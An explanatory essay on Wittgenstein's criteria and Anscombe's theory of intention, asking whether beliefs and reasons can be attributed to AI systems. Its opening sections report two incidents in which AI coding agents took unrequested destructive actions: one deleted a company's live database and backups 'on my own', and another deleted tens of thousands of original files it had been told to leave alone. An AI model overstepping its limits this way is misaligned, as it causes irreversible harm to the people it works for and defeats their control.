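# Grammatical criteria for attributing intentions, beliefs and reasons, and their application to AI systems

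## The question and the terms it needs

People explain one another's conduct by citing beliefs, intentions and reasons. A mental predicate is an expression that describes a subject's psychology, such as "believes that it is raining" or "intends to leave", and applying one to a subject is an attribution. Philosophers disagree about what an attribution commits the speaker to. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) hold that public rules govern the use of mental predicates, and that a competent speaker can apply them correctly without a theory of what goes on inside a person. Others hold that attributions are claims about the causes of behaviour, or about the brain, and so can be false for reasons that no onlooker could see. The dispute was linked to machines early on. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in their *Introduction* to the collection *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*,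 note that Wittgenstein discussed whether a machine can think in his *Blue Book* of 1933, and that Alan Turing, whom many regard as the founder of AI research, attended his Cambridge lectures in 1939.

Elizabeth Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein, set the terms for later work on intention in her book *Intention* (1957). In one of its examples, a man works the handle of a pump, and water runs into the tank of a house. A passer-by will say that he is pumping water and that he intends to fill the tank. If the passer-by learns that the man knows the water is poisoned, she may say that he intends to poison the people in the house.

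In April 2026 an AI coding tool deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The tool, Cursor, was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the tool had been carrying out a routine task, that nobody had asked for a deletion, and that the backups were deleted too. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the tool to explain itself, its reply contained the words "I decided to do it on my own" and gave a purpose, to fix a mismatch in login credentials. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes another part of the reply, which described a guess that the deletion would affect only "staging", the test version of the system. Crane later announced that the company had recovered the data.

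The passer-by and Crane both rely on outward evidence. The passer-by goes by the man's movements, the pump, the tank and perhaps what the man says when asked. Crane went by the tool's commands, their effects and the text of its reply; as an outside customer, he could not examine the model's computations. Yet "intends", "decided" and "guessed" are all mental predicates, and people apply them as readily to the tool as to the man. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a similar accident, known from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer had told a coding tool to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While clearing a test folder, the tool followed 614 shortcuts back to the originals and deleted 48,218 original files. The article explains that the AI "did not recognize" the shortcuts for what they were, which is how one would explain the same mistake by a new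 colleague.

An engineer who asks "why did it do that?" may be asking for a cause or for a reason. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) distinguishes asking "why?" to learn a cause (the lights went out because a fuse blew) from asking it to learn someone's reason (he went back to his office because he needed more coffee). Much of what Crane wrote answers the request for a cause. Jacobs reports that the cloud provider's interface let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, that the backups sat on that same volume, and that the access token had broader permissions than it should have. All of that could be true of a tool that had no reasons. It is harder to say whether this tool had any, and what would settle the matter.

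### Models, agents and their inner workings

A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text and usually train further to converse and carry out tasks. According to Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the network usually first learns to predict missing text across a very large body of human writing, and developers then adjust it to follow the flow of a conversation and fit the norms they have chosen. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights. When the model handles an input, it computes further numbers, called activations. The model's inner workings are these computations over weights and activations, while a person's are neural events.

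An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Many models write out some working before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. The reply that Crane received was not a chain of thought in this sense, because the tool wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question. Reading a chain of thought is different from examining the model's internal computations, because the text is itself output, although the model then takes it as input for what comes next. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's outputs by examining those computations, roughly as neuroscience tries to explain a person's behaviour by examining the brain.

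### The Cartesian picture

The idea that attributions of mental states must refer to something hidden has a classic source in René Descartes (1596–1650). In the *Second Meditation*, Descartes sets aside everything he can doubt and finds that he cannot doubt his own existence as a thing that thinks, where thinking includes doubting, understanding, affirming, denying and willing. He concludes that he can perceive his own mind more easily and evidently than anything else. But when he looks out of the window at men crossing the square, he asks whether he sees anything more than hats and coats that could conceal automatons, and answers that he *judges* that they are men. The remark is part of an argument about perception, but it has come to illustrate a general view of the mind. The Cartesian picture here means the idea that mental words name inner items which their owner knows directly and everyone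 else can only infer.

Judges have said that nobody can look into the mind of the accused, so juries must infer mental states from conduct. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff sets out the reasoning behind this view. He compares the jury's inference with that of a doctor who infers measles from a rash, which is a good inference because others have observed the rash and the virus together. But if minds are private, no one has ever observed another person's behaviour together with that person's mental state. I can observe the two together only in my own case, as when I touch a fire, feel pain and wince. On this view, when another body winces, I infer by analogy that it too has a mind with a pain in it.

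Duff thinks this is a poor inference. It generalises to everyone from a single case, and nobody could check the result even in principle. Asking the other person does not help, because on the Cartesian picture a listener hears only sounds and must infer a mind behind them before they can count as testimony. He accepts that defenders of the analogy have further replies.

Rejecting the immaterial soul does not by itself remove the difficulty. A materialist may hold that the mind is the brain, and that a good enough scanner would show us other people's thoughts. Duff replies that someone must first find out which brain states go with pain, and that this requires a way of telling that a person is in pain without the scanner. If the only other way is inference from one's own case, the materialist faces the same difficulty as Descartes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*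 suggests that philosophy from Descartes to the cognitive science of the late twentieth century has arguably relied on a related, unstated assumption that there could be a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know. Wittgenstein argued that such a language is impossible.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who objects to an attribution on the ground that nobody has looked inside may have any of three claims in mind.

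(a) One needs a theory of a subject's inner workings before one may attribute beliefs to it.

(b) Facts about a subject's inner workings can overturn an attribution.

(c) Having a belief consists in having certain inner workings.

Each of these claims has a counterpart for intentions and for reasons. Claim (a) is about what entitles a speaker to make an attribution, (b) is about what can count against an attribution already made, and (c) is about what belief is.

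One of Duff's examples shows how (a) and (b) come apart. Ian's hand strikes Pat on the chin. An onlooker says that Ian meant to hit her, and has every right to say so: he saw the swing, and perhaps he had heard the quarrel before it. He knows nothing about motor nerves and does not need to. Suppose a neurologist then shows, from recordings made at the time, that Ian's arm moved in an involuntary spasm. The onlooker takes back what he said. He has accepted that a fact about Ian's inner workings can overturn an attribution, and he can still deny that he needed a theory of those workings before he spoke. Nor has he taken any view on what an intention consists in. (Duff himself uses the case to explain why the division between visible bodies and hidden minds seems so natural.)

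Claim (c) can also be true without (a). According to Shevlin, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held a version of (c), that beliefs are real informational structures in the brain. But Fodor's argument began from the everyday success of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, which he thought was "beyond rational dispute", and people had that success long before anyone had a theory of the structures. Speaks makes the corresponding point that how we learn of intentions, by watching what people do, does not settle what intentions are. Physicists learn about electrons from the blips on a measuring device, but it does not follow that electrons depend on blips.

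(c) implies (b), because if having a belief consisted in a certain inner process, proof that the process was missing would refute the attribution. The reverse fails because evidence can refute a claim without being what the claim is about. For example, a receipt can refute an accusation of theft, even though buying a coat does not consist in having a receipt.

One can also accept (b) for some mental predicates and reject it for others. Shevlin's example is aphantasia. People with this condition (around 4 per cent, on some estimates) report little or no mental imagery, but many of them do well at tasks that other people perform with imagery, such as working out how an object would look if rotated. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, because our concept of imagery includes some constraint on how the task is done. Shevlin calls such lower-level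 facts "spoilers" for an attribution. He thinks belief and desire are much less sensitive to them than imagery, pain or emotion.

Much of the argument about AI fails to distinguish the three claims. Shevlin quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who says that a language model is "just a statistical algorithm" and does not think. This might mean that nobody has yet supplied a theory that would entitle us to say it thinks. It might mean that what we know of the algorithm cancels the evidence of the model's conversation, or that thinking consists in some other process which the model lacks. Each of these needs a different reply. Shevlin replies to the idea that a full description of the algorithm leaves no room for psychology. Human brains presumably have such descriptions too, and we do not conclude that people lack beliefs. This does not answer anyone who can name the particular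 process that belief requires and show that the model lacks it.

### Four positions

Four positions recur in the literature. In their usual forms, all four allow that ordinary speakers can attribute beliefs to one another without a theory of the brain, but they differ on (b) and (c).

On the grammatical view, public criteria govern mental predicates, which cannot be reduced to behaviour or to brain states. "Grammar" is Wittgenstein's word for the rules for the meaningful use of an expression, including what counts as grounds for applying it. A criterion is a ground that belongs to the expression's meaning, whereas a symptom is something we have only learned from experience goes along with what the expression describes. Holders of the view reject (a) and (c). Anscombe argued that to call an action intentional is not to mention an extra feature it had when it was done, and that an inquiry into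 intention should begin with what a person actually does. Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, describes her position as the claim that the intention is an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. This does not make her a behaviourist, as Holton points out in *Anscombe II*. Holders of the view disagree about (b). Most accept that circumstances can defeat a criterion, but they dispute whether a discovery about nerves or weights could do so on its own.

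The causal account, best known from a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson, holds that acting for a reason is having one's action caused, in the right way, by the belief and desire that make up the reason. Its proponents accept (b). If Ian's wish to hurt Pat played no part in moving his arm, he did not hit her for that reason. They also accept a version of (c) for reasons, because they think acting on a reason consists partly in a causal history, but the account leaves open what a belief is. They can reject (a), because people often know that one thing caused another without knowing how.

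Brain-based accounts identify an intention with a neural state or process. They accept (c) outright and therefore also (b), since what the brain was doing can show that someone did not intend what he seemed to intend. They usually give a qualified no to (a), treating everyday attributions as useful guesses that neuroscience may confirm or correct. On a stricter version, these attributions would not count as knowledge until neuroscience had confirmed them.

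Interpretationism, associated with Daniel Dennett and in another form with Davidson, is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour is well understood by attributing them to it. Interpretationists reject (a), and they also reject (c), since they think any inner workings that sustain the right pattern of behaviour are enough. They can accept (b) mainly where facts about the inner workings show how the system would behave in situations nobody has observed, though some add a requirement on the workings themselves. In the case of the PocketOS deletion, an interpretationist would first ask whether the belief that the volume held only test data makes sense of the other commands the tool issued.

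## The grammatical view of belief and other mental predicates

Defenders of the grammatical view take their arguments mainly from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953 with an English translation by Anscombe. In many of the book's numbered remarks, Wittgenstein argues with an unnamed objector, and commentators disagree about how much positive doctrine the remarks contain.

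Wittgenstein traces the Cartesian picture to a mistake about language. We expect nouns to name objects, as "tree" and "foot" do, so we ask what kind of object "mind" names, and the candidates seem to be the brain and a soul. Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, calls the Cartesian picture the inner-object model. According to Schroeder, Wittgenstein's complaint is that Descartes made mind and body too alike, rather than too different, because he treated thoughts and feelings as further objects that happen to be in a private place.

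Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, gave a similar diagnosis in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He called the error a category mistake. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way the things he has seen are organised, not another building he has missed. Someone who has watched a person argue, plan and correct her own errors, and then asks where her mind is, makes the same kind of mistake. Ryle proposed that "believes" describes a disposition, as "brittle" does. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, even if it sits untouched on a shelf for years. Belief shows itself in many more ways than brittleness does. A man who believes the ice is thin tells people so, skates warily, warns his children and imagines accidents. Wittgenstein also calls believing a kind of disposition that lasts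 whether or not the believer is expressing it.

### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein introduced the distinction between a criterion and a symptom with a medical example. Suppose doctors define angina (here a disease of the throat) as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, and someone asks a doctor how she knows that a patient has it. If she answers that she found the bacillus in his blood, she has given the criterion. If she answers that his throat is inflamed, she has given a symptom, because doctors learned only from experience that sore throats go with the bacillus. "Anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is therefore a hypothesis that a later case could refute, whereas "anyone with this infection has angina" restates the definition.

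In *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, Hertzberg gives the example of a goal in football, for which the criterion is that the ball crosses the goal line while in play. Somebody outside the stadium can tell from the roar of the crowd that the home team has scored, but a roar is not what "goal" means. The rules that connect the word "goal" with the ball crossing the line are part of the word's grammar in Wittgenstein's sense. Such rules can change. The criterion of death used to be that the heart had stopped, but Hertzberg notes that in some countries the legal criterion is now based on the brain. Wittgenstein thought that doctors often use the name of a disease without having decided which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and that they manage perfectly well.

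The bacillus is a misleading model for belief in one respect, because it is a single hidden fact that decides the matter. Interpreters usually describe the criteria for mental predicates differently. *Second Thoughts about Criteria* (Wright, 1984) lists five features. Recognising that someone satisfies the criteria can give knowledge that withstands scepticism. The criteria are necessarily good evidence, and so fix what the predicate means. There are usually several of them, and they are always public. Further information can always cancel the support they give.

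Suppose Maria believes that the last train leaves at 11.40. She says so when a friend asks, gets up from dinner at 11.15, would bet against anyone who said midnight, and is surprised to find the station closed when she arrives. Each of these is a ground for saying that she believes it, and nobody needed research to discover this. A person who saw no connection between such things and what Maria believes would not yet know what "believes" means. Suppose her friend has also noticed that she taps her watch whenever she thinks she has a train to catch. The tapping is a symptom, because he could discover that it goes with the belief only if he could already tell, from what she said and did, when she had the belief. A pattern in a brain scan would also be a symptom, which is why Duff's materialist needed a way of recognising pain without the scanner.

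Finding this account of belief in Wittgenstein takes some interpretation. Hertzberg counts 41 remarks in the *Investigations* that contain the word "criterion", of which 39 concern things we attribute to people, such as understanding, reading or having a sensation, but he does not list belief. The extension to belief rests on a passage in Part II, where Wittgenstein writes that another person's behaviour and words show him what that person believes, and on the general remark in section 580: "An 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria." *Wittgenstein on Inner Processes and Outward Criteria* (1977) suggests that readers who find this sentence unproblematic have probably misunderstood it. The more defensible reading is that a *word* for an inner process has a meaning only if speakers have some public way of telling when it applies. The sentence could also mean that no inner process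 ever occurs without an outward sign, but that is plainly false.

### The private diary and the beetle

The argument for that reading begins with a man who keeps a diary of a sensation that has no natural outward expression. He writes "S" on every day when it returns. He cannot explain "S" to anyone else. He can only concentrate on the sensation and try to fix in his mind that "S" stands for it. Wittgenstein asks what would make a later entry correct. The man can appeal to his memory of the first occasion, but he can check that memory only against further impressions of the same kind. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that the news in it is true.

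Wittgenstein concludes that in such a case "we can't talk about 'right'". Schroeder finds this a little exaggerated, because the diarist would still do wrong if he wrote "S" on a day when nothing had seemed to him like S. But the diarist cannot make an honest mistake. A natural objection is that some statements are true although nobody could ever check them. For example, Queen Victoria may have remembered her wedding day just before she died. Schroeder replies that we understand this statement because we can tell in countless other cases whether someone is remembering something, but there are no such cases for "S".

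The argument is better read as the claim that nothing would count as the diarist's memory being accurate, however good his memory was. Some critics instead read it as scepticism about memory, and object that such scepticism would destroy public language as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this reading among the preconceptions that philosophers have read into the text, though it adds that every reading of the argument, including its own, is controversial. In section 270, Wittgenstein imagines that the diarist finds that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The sign then acquires a use, since he can report the rise without an instrument, but it no longer matters whether he has identified the sensation correctly.

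In section 293, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only from his own. The boxes might contain quite different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If the word "beetle" still has a use in these people's language, it is not used to name what is in the box, because the contents make no difference to how anyone uses the word. Wittgenstein concludes that *if* we treat "pain" as the name of a private object, the object is irrelevant to the word's meaning. Since pain obviously is relevant to the meaning of "pain", we should stop treating the word that way.

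So the argument refutes only the Cartesian version of claim (c) of the previous section, in which the inner item is one that only its owner could know. It does not show that the boxes are empty or that people have no sensations. It also does not refute the view that beliefs are brain states, though some of its users would like it to. The beetle is an item that no one else could find and that affects nothing in public, whereas a surgeon or a scanner can find neural events, and these events move people's limbs. Claim (b) and the non-Cartesian versions of (c) therefore still stand.

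Wittgenstein makes a related argument about other people's pain. Saying that someone else has the same thing I have when I am in pain does not explain what it is for him to be in pain. Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as when it is five o'clock here. I know what it is for two places on earth to have the same time, but nobody has said what would make it five o'clock on the sun. Schroeder adds that feeling a pain does not teach me what it is for a particular person to have one, because I do not also feel an owner of the pain. For that I need the concept of pain, which includes a way of telling who is in pain, by who cries out, limps or holds his jaw.

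### Avowals and Moore's paradox

Even if attributions to other people rest on criteria, Wittgenstein holds that I use none in my own case. In section 244 he describes how a child who has hurt himself cries, and how adults then teach him exclamations and later sentences, such as "I'm in pain", that replace the crying. The child says this without first looking inward and identifying what he finds there. Statements of this kind are called avowals, and they include "I intend to go" and "I believe it's going to rain".

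This gives a different explanation of people's authority about their own minds. On the Cartesian picture, I am right about my pain because I have the best view of it. Vaaja, in *Wittgenstein's "Inner and Outer"*, argues that for Wittgenstein the authority comes from the role that people's statements about their own minds play. If a man said that he knew what "pain" meant but was not sure whether *this* was pain, we would not correct him, because we would not understand what he was telling us. When someone says he is in pain, listeners may suspect that he is insincere, but they cannot make sense of the idea that he is sincere but mistaken. Wittgenstein even denied that I can be said to *know* that I am in pain, except perhaps as a joke. Schroeder explains that we speak of knowledge only where someone could have been ignorant or wrong, just as nobody wins a game that nobody can lose. One can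 accept the account of avowals without accepting this restriction on the word "know".

Avowals of belief are less secure than avowals of pain. A man may sincerely say that he trusts his business partner while he checks the accounts every night, and his friends may rightly tell him that he does not trust her at all. Even so, "I believe" differs from "he believes" in more than the person it refers to, as a puzzle noticed by the philosopher G. E. Moore shows. It is absurd for me to say "It is raining but I do not believe it", even though it could be raining without my believing it. The absurdity arises only in the first person and the present tense. Another person can sensibly say of me "It is raining but he does not believe it", and tomorrow I can say that it was raining and I did not believe it.

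If "I believe" reported a state that the speaker had observed in himself, Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe it", would combine a report about the weather with a report about the speaker. It should then be no stranger than "It is raining and my pulse is slow". Wittgenstein explains that "I believe it is raining" is used much like "It is raining", perhaps with less confidence. Someone who wants to know whether he believes that it is raining will normally look out of the window. So the speaker of Moore's sentence makes a claim and takes it back. Wittgenstein imagines a language whose speakers express their own belief only by tone of voice. They have a verb for saying what other people are inclined to assert, but it lacks a first-person present form, so the paradox could not arise.

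He also says that Moore's sentence would make ordinary sense only if I listened to my own words as other people do and worked out from them what I believed, as if two people were speaking through my mouth.

Defenders of inner states explain the absurdity of Moore's paradox differently. Anyone who asserts something presents himself as believing it, so a speaker who adds that he does not believe it undercuts his own assertion, whatever sort of state belief may be. This seems to explain the absurdity equally well, so the paradox does not refute the idea that beliefs are inner states, though it does refute the idea that "I believe" is the same kind of report as "he believes", made from a better vantage point. Nor can "I believe" merely be a way of asserting things, because "Suppose I believe that it is raining" does not mean "Suppose it is raining". Wittgenstein says that this supposition draws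 on the whole ordinary use of the verb, including its use about other people.

### Pretence and behaviourism

A behaviourist, in the philosophical sense, thinks that statements about the mind mean no more than statements about behaviour. In section 307 the objector asks whether Wittgenstein is a behaviourist in disguise. Wittgenstein had already answered that there could be no greater difference than that between pain behaviour with pain and pain behaviour without it. He accepts that people remember things, and even that a mental process of remembering takes place, if this just means that someone has remembered. But he denies that the picture of an inner process explains how we use the word "remember". In his view the trouble starts when we speak of mental "processes" and "states", leave open what they are, and assume that we may learn more about them one day. This looks harmless, but we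 have already decided to think of them on the model of physical processes. The behaviourist does the same, fails to find the process, and concludes that there is nothing there.

The possibility of pretence also separates the grammatical view from behaviourism. An actor who is not in pain can satisfy every criterion of pain that an audience can see, and a patient can hide his pain. Behaviour can also mislead about belief. If Maria believes her train leaves at 11.40 but secretly wants to miss it, she will stay at the table until midnight. If she wants her friend to miss it, she will tell him the wrong time. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what else she believes and wants, so a list of behaviour could be equivalent to the belief only if it already mentioned other mental states. This is a problem for Ryle if he meant his talk of dispositions to translate "believes" into statements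 about what a person would do. He expected readers to call his book behaviourist and thought the label harmless.

Schroeder gives several reasons why the constant possibility of pretence does not mean that we never know what others think. Deceit is a kind of behaviour with its own criteria, and we can usually say what further evidence would expose it. It requires a motive and considerable intelligence, which is why nobody suspects a baby of faking. We can imagine a context in which any single groan is a sham, but not one in which months of life with an obvious and severe injury are. The mere possibility that a statement is false is also no reason to doubt it. Vaaja adds that evidence of sincerity, such as a glance or a tone of voice, is often too subtle to describe. A court might argue at length over whether a man was irritated, but not over the result of a sum. Wittgenstein took this difference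 to be a feature of the concepts, and did not think it made our knowledge of one another inferior.

In all these examples, further behaviour or circumstances defeat the criteria, as when the patient grins behind the doctor's back. The examples do not show whether a fact about someone's nerves could also defeat the criteria.

### Pain that never shows

In *Brains and Behavior*, an essay from the early 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves never to wince, cry out or flinch. They mention their pains only in a calm and pleasant voice, and in a later version of the story they do not even admit to having them. Putnam was explicitly arguing against behaviourists who think that "pain" means some pattern of behaviour. He compared pain with a disease that doctors first know only from its symptoms.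 Once they have found the virus, they can say that someone has the disease without the symptoms, and even that some people with the symptoms did not have it.

Holders of the grammatical view can accept that a super-spartan could exist, because their claim that pain behaviour belongs to the concept of pain does not imply that it accompanies every pain. They object to the inference that everyone could therefore be a super-spartan. In section 345 Wittgenstein questions the principle that what sometimes happens might always happen, and one of his counterexamples is orders. People sometimes disobey orders, but if no one had ever obeyed one, there would be no such thing as an order. Similarly, if no one had ever shown pain, nobody could have taught anyone the word. Putnam's story makes sense to us because we learned the word in a community where people do cry out, and because he tells us that the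 super-spartans dislike their pains and struggle to hide them.

This is a good answer to anyone who uses the story to show that pain has no conceptual tie to behaviour. It works less well against the more modest conclusion that we can sometimes attribute pain on the basis of inner workings, without supporting behaviour. Suppose we found in silent super-spartans the same brain activity that accompanies pain in us, and evidence that they had been trained in self-control. It would then be reasonable to say that they are in pain. Defenders of the grammatical view can call the brain activity a symptom that we learned to trust by way of criteria in our own community. But they have to allow that symptoms can sometimes support an attribution when the criteria do not settle the question.

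### Evidence for an inner cause

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor attacked the distinction itself in *Operationalism and Ordinary Language* (1965). As they read Wittgenstein, behaviour must be connected with a mental state either by the meaning of the word or by an observed correlation. Since nobody can observe another person's pain separately from all his behaviour, the connection must hold by meaning. Chihara and Fodor replied that there is a third option. Physicists infer from a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber that a charged particle has passed through. They never observed particles independently to establish that trails go with them, and a trail is not part of what "particle" means. They accept that there are particles because a theory that includes them explains the trails and much else. Perhaps we accept that other people have beliefs and pains for the same sort of reason, and a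 child who learns to talk about minds learns a network of connected ideas, with no separate criterion for each.

Defenders of the grammatical view usually reply that we do not treat other people's mental states as hypotheses. Wittgenstein challenges the reader to try, in a real case, to doubt someone else's fear or pain, and he calls pity a form of conviction that the other person is in pain. Both remarks are plausible, but they do not rule out that such judgements are supported by explanatory inference, because a person can make an inference so fluently that she does not notice it.

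A better reply is to ask what makes the inferred cause a *belief*. The theory has to describe this cause as the sort of state that leads Maria to leave dinner at 11.15 if she wants to get home, and to be surprised when the station is closed. But these are the grounds that count as criteria on the grammatical view, so the criteria are still part of the meaning of the word. Chihara and Fodor can accept much of this, provided that the behaviour is tied to the theory as a whole and not to each predicate separately. They still need to explain avowals, since I am not proposing a theory to explain my own behaviour when I tell you what I believe.

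Chihara and Fodor showed that criteria and observed correlations are not the only options, so the failure of one does not prove the other. But they did not show that a speaker could understand "believes" without knowing how people's words and actions show what they believe.

### Knowledge from criteria that can fail

John McDowell's *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982) raises a problem within the view. Suppose a person satisfies the criteria for pain in two cases but is pretending in one of them. If an observer has exactly the same to go on in both, it is hard to see how he could *know* in the genuine case that the person is in pain, since for all he can tell the person might be pretending. Rather than deny that we have such knowledge, McDowell concluded that interpreters were wrong to think a pretender satisfies the criteria. A pretender only seems to satisfy them, whereas in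 the genuine case others can see the person's pain itself.

Wright raises the same difficulty and considers how a defender of defeasible criteria might answer. One idea is that the connection is a convention of language, so that a sceptic who questions it is only objecting to how we talk. Wright replies that conventions can be foolish. If people agreed that snowdrops by the end of January justify the claim that March will be dry, we would call it a superstition. Another idea is to weaken knowledge, so that "I know that he is in pain" means only that my present information includes satisfied criteria and nothing that defeats them. But then, after finding out that he was shamming, I could truthfully say that I used to know that he was in pain, and nobody uses "know" that way.

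Wright thinks that the problem survives even if we stop talking about knowledge. Whoever asserts that Jones is in pain expects that no later evidence will overturn the claim, and people act on what he says because of that expectation. The sceptic can ask what makes the expectation reasonable. This question is closer to the problem of induction, which arises for any claim that later evidence could upset, including claims about trains and weather. It is no longer the Cartesian problem of how to get from outer behaviour to a hidden mind. That change seems to me a considerable gain, though less than the sceptic-proof knowledge that some advocates of criteria had promised.

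*Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* argues that McDowell's solution rests on inconsistent premises. McDowell starts from the assumption that we cannot tell genuine experiences from deceptive ones and tries to block the inference from there to scepticism, but the view he needs to do this appears to conflict with that assumption. Whether or not McDowell is right, ordinary practice changes very little. When the actor gets up and bows, both McDowell and a defender of defeasible criteria withdraw the attribution of pain. The defender says that the actor satisfied the criteria for pain and that the bow defeated them, while McDowell says that the actor never satisfied them.

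### Rules of language or reminders of use

Much of this debate assumes that "criterion" is a technical term for one kind of evidence. In a 1974 essay, Gordon Baker hailed criteria as the basis of a new theory of meaning. Wright came to doubt whether the notion he had tried to sharpen was Wittgenstein's. According to Hertzberg, the assumption goes back to the passage on angina in the *Blue Book*, which attracted far more attention than Wittgenstein's everyday use of the word justified. After the early 1980s most commentators lost interest in criteria, and Baker's later essays hardly mention them.

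P. M. S. Hacker, who has written the most detailed commentary on the *Investigations*, agrees that criteria are not part of a theory. He reads the remark about outward criteria as a summary of grammatical rules, which settle what we call "inner". He allows that the word "criterion" replaced an earlier expression of Wittgenstein's that did have a theoretical role. But Hacker thinks the rules are definite enough for a philosopher to state them and to say when others break them. He accuses neuroscientists of breaking them when they say that the brain believes or decides.

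On Hertzberg's more modest reading, criteria are roughly what people would offer in answer to questions such as "When do we say that?" or "How does one tell?", when they are learning a practice or suspect that they are talking past each other. In 21 of the 41 remarks, the word "criterion" occurs in a question, which Wittgenstein often leaves the reader to answer. He sometimes suggests that the criteria vary with context, or that there are none.

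The difference affects both the objections and the question of who has authority over the use of a word. Wright's five features can clash only if someone claims that all criteria have all five. A reader who follows Hertzberg doesn't claim this, but loses the general answer to the sceptic. On authority, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dispute among interpreters over whether our ability to tell sense from nonsense needs a philosophical foundation, such as a theory of criteria, or whether any competent speaker has as much authority as a philosopher. Claim (a), that one needs a theory of a subject's inner workings before one may attribute beliefs to it, is false on either view, because a theory of meaning is not a theory of inner workings.

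The disagreement is clearest in new cases. If Hacker is right, the existing rules for "believes" may already exclude some subjects, and a philosopher can say so by describing the rules. On Hertzberg's account, the philosopher can ask speakers when they would say that such a subject believes something, and may find that they disagree or have not decided, as happened with "dead" once machines could keep a heart beating.

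## Anscombe's account of intention and reasons for action

Anscombe's *Intention* examines the word "intention" and its relatives as Wittgenstein examined "pain" and "believe". We use these words to announce what we are going to do, to call an action intentional, and to say what further intention someone had in acting. Anscombe warns that a philosopher who studied only one of these uses would probably say things that are false of the others. Most of the book concerns intentional action, which Anscombe proposes to recognise by asking "Why are you doing that?" and looking at what kind of answer the person can give.

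Anscombe needed such a procedure for an argument about murder. In 1956 she opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as American president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One of his defenders replied that Truman had only signed an order. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, describes how the philosopher Nowell-Smith turned this into a dilemma the following year. If Truman's act was only the signing, it contained nothing to condemn. If it included the deaths that followed, it was unclear why it should not also include the lives he expected to save. Anscombe was then giving the lectures that became *Intention*.

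### Intending and predicting

A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be making a prediction or expressing an intention. Speaks points out that she would defend the two differently. She would support a prediction with evidence, for instance that she has failed every other exam in the course. She would explain an intention by saying what attracts her about failing, perhaps that it would annoy her parents. She could also say "Because I always do what I want", which sounds like evidence but supports the claim only if she already intends to fail.

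Anscombe counts expressions of intention as predictions in a broad sense, since they are about what will happen. They differ from other predictions because the speaker backs them, if at all, with a reason for acting rather than a reason for thinking them true. She can therefore describe the difference without mentioning an inner state that expressions of intention report and other predictions do not.

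In *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, McGinn traces the beginnings of this account to Wittgenstein. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a man says that he is going to take two powders now and will be sick in half an hour. He bases the prediction that he will be sick on what he knows about the powders, but he does not base the statement that he will take them on watching himself. Wittgenstein thought that to explain the difference we have to look at what led up to each statement, which in the case of taking the powders is some thought about what to do. He thought it explained nothing to call the man an agent in one case and an observer in the other. In another example, a man decides to ring a bell at five o'clock and raises his arm when the clock strikes. It would be absurd for him to add "and lo and behold, my arm went up!" Wittgenstein suggests that the absence of surprise is a mark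 of voluntary movement.

"I intend to ring the bell" is an avowal, like "I'm in pain". Wittgenstein held that an avowal of pain can be false only if the speaker is insincere, but "I'm going to ring the bell at five" can also turn out false because the speaker never rings it.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe proposes that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Explaining this sense as a request for the person's reason for acting would be circular, because we would then need to know what a reason for acting is. So she begins with the answers that reject the question.

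Anna has knocked a cup off the table, and her flatmate asks her why. She rejects the question if she answers "I wasn't aware that I had" or says that the movement was involuntary. But Anscombe can't simply use the word "involuntary", because it raises the same problem as "intentional". She instead picks out such movements using what she calls knowledge without observation. A person normally knows whether his knee is bent without looking, and without relying on a tingle or any other sensation that he could describe separately. He knows in the same way of the jerk that his body sometimes gives as he falls asleep, but he can find out what caused it only by investigating.

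Speaks adds the example of a patient who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She is aware of the movement and may know its cause, but she is not moving her arm intentionally. The question must therefore also not apply when someone knows what her body is doing only because she has observed it. In her summary, Anscombe likewise describes intentional actions as things a person knows about "not just because he observes them".

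Anna might also say "The doorbell startled me". This is harder to classify, because she knows without observation what made her jump and can say so at once, as she could with a reason. Anscombe calls such a cause a mental cause. Another example is a hissing snake that makes someone gasp. Thoughts can also startle people, so reasons cannot be distinguished from causes by saying that only reasons are thoughts. Wiseman imagines a woman who suddenly thinks "I must fetch him!" and is so upset by the thought that she leaves the room for some fresh air. The thought caused her to leave, but she did not leave in order to fetch him.

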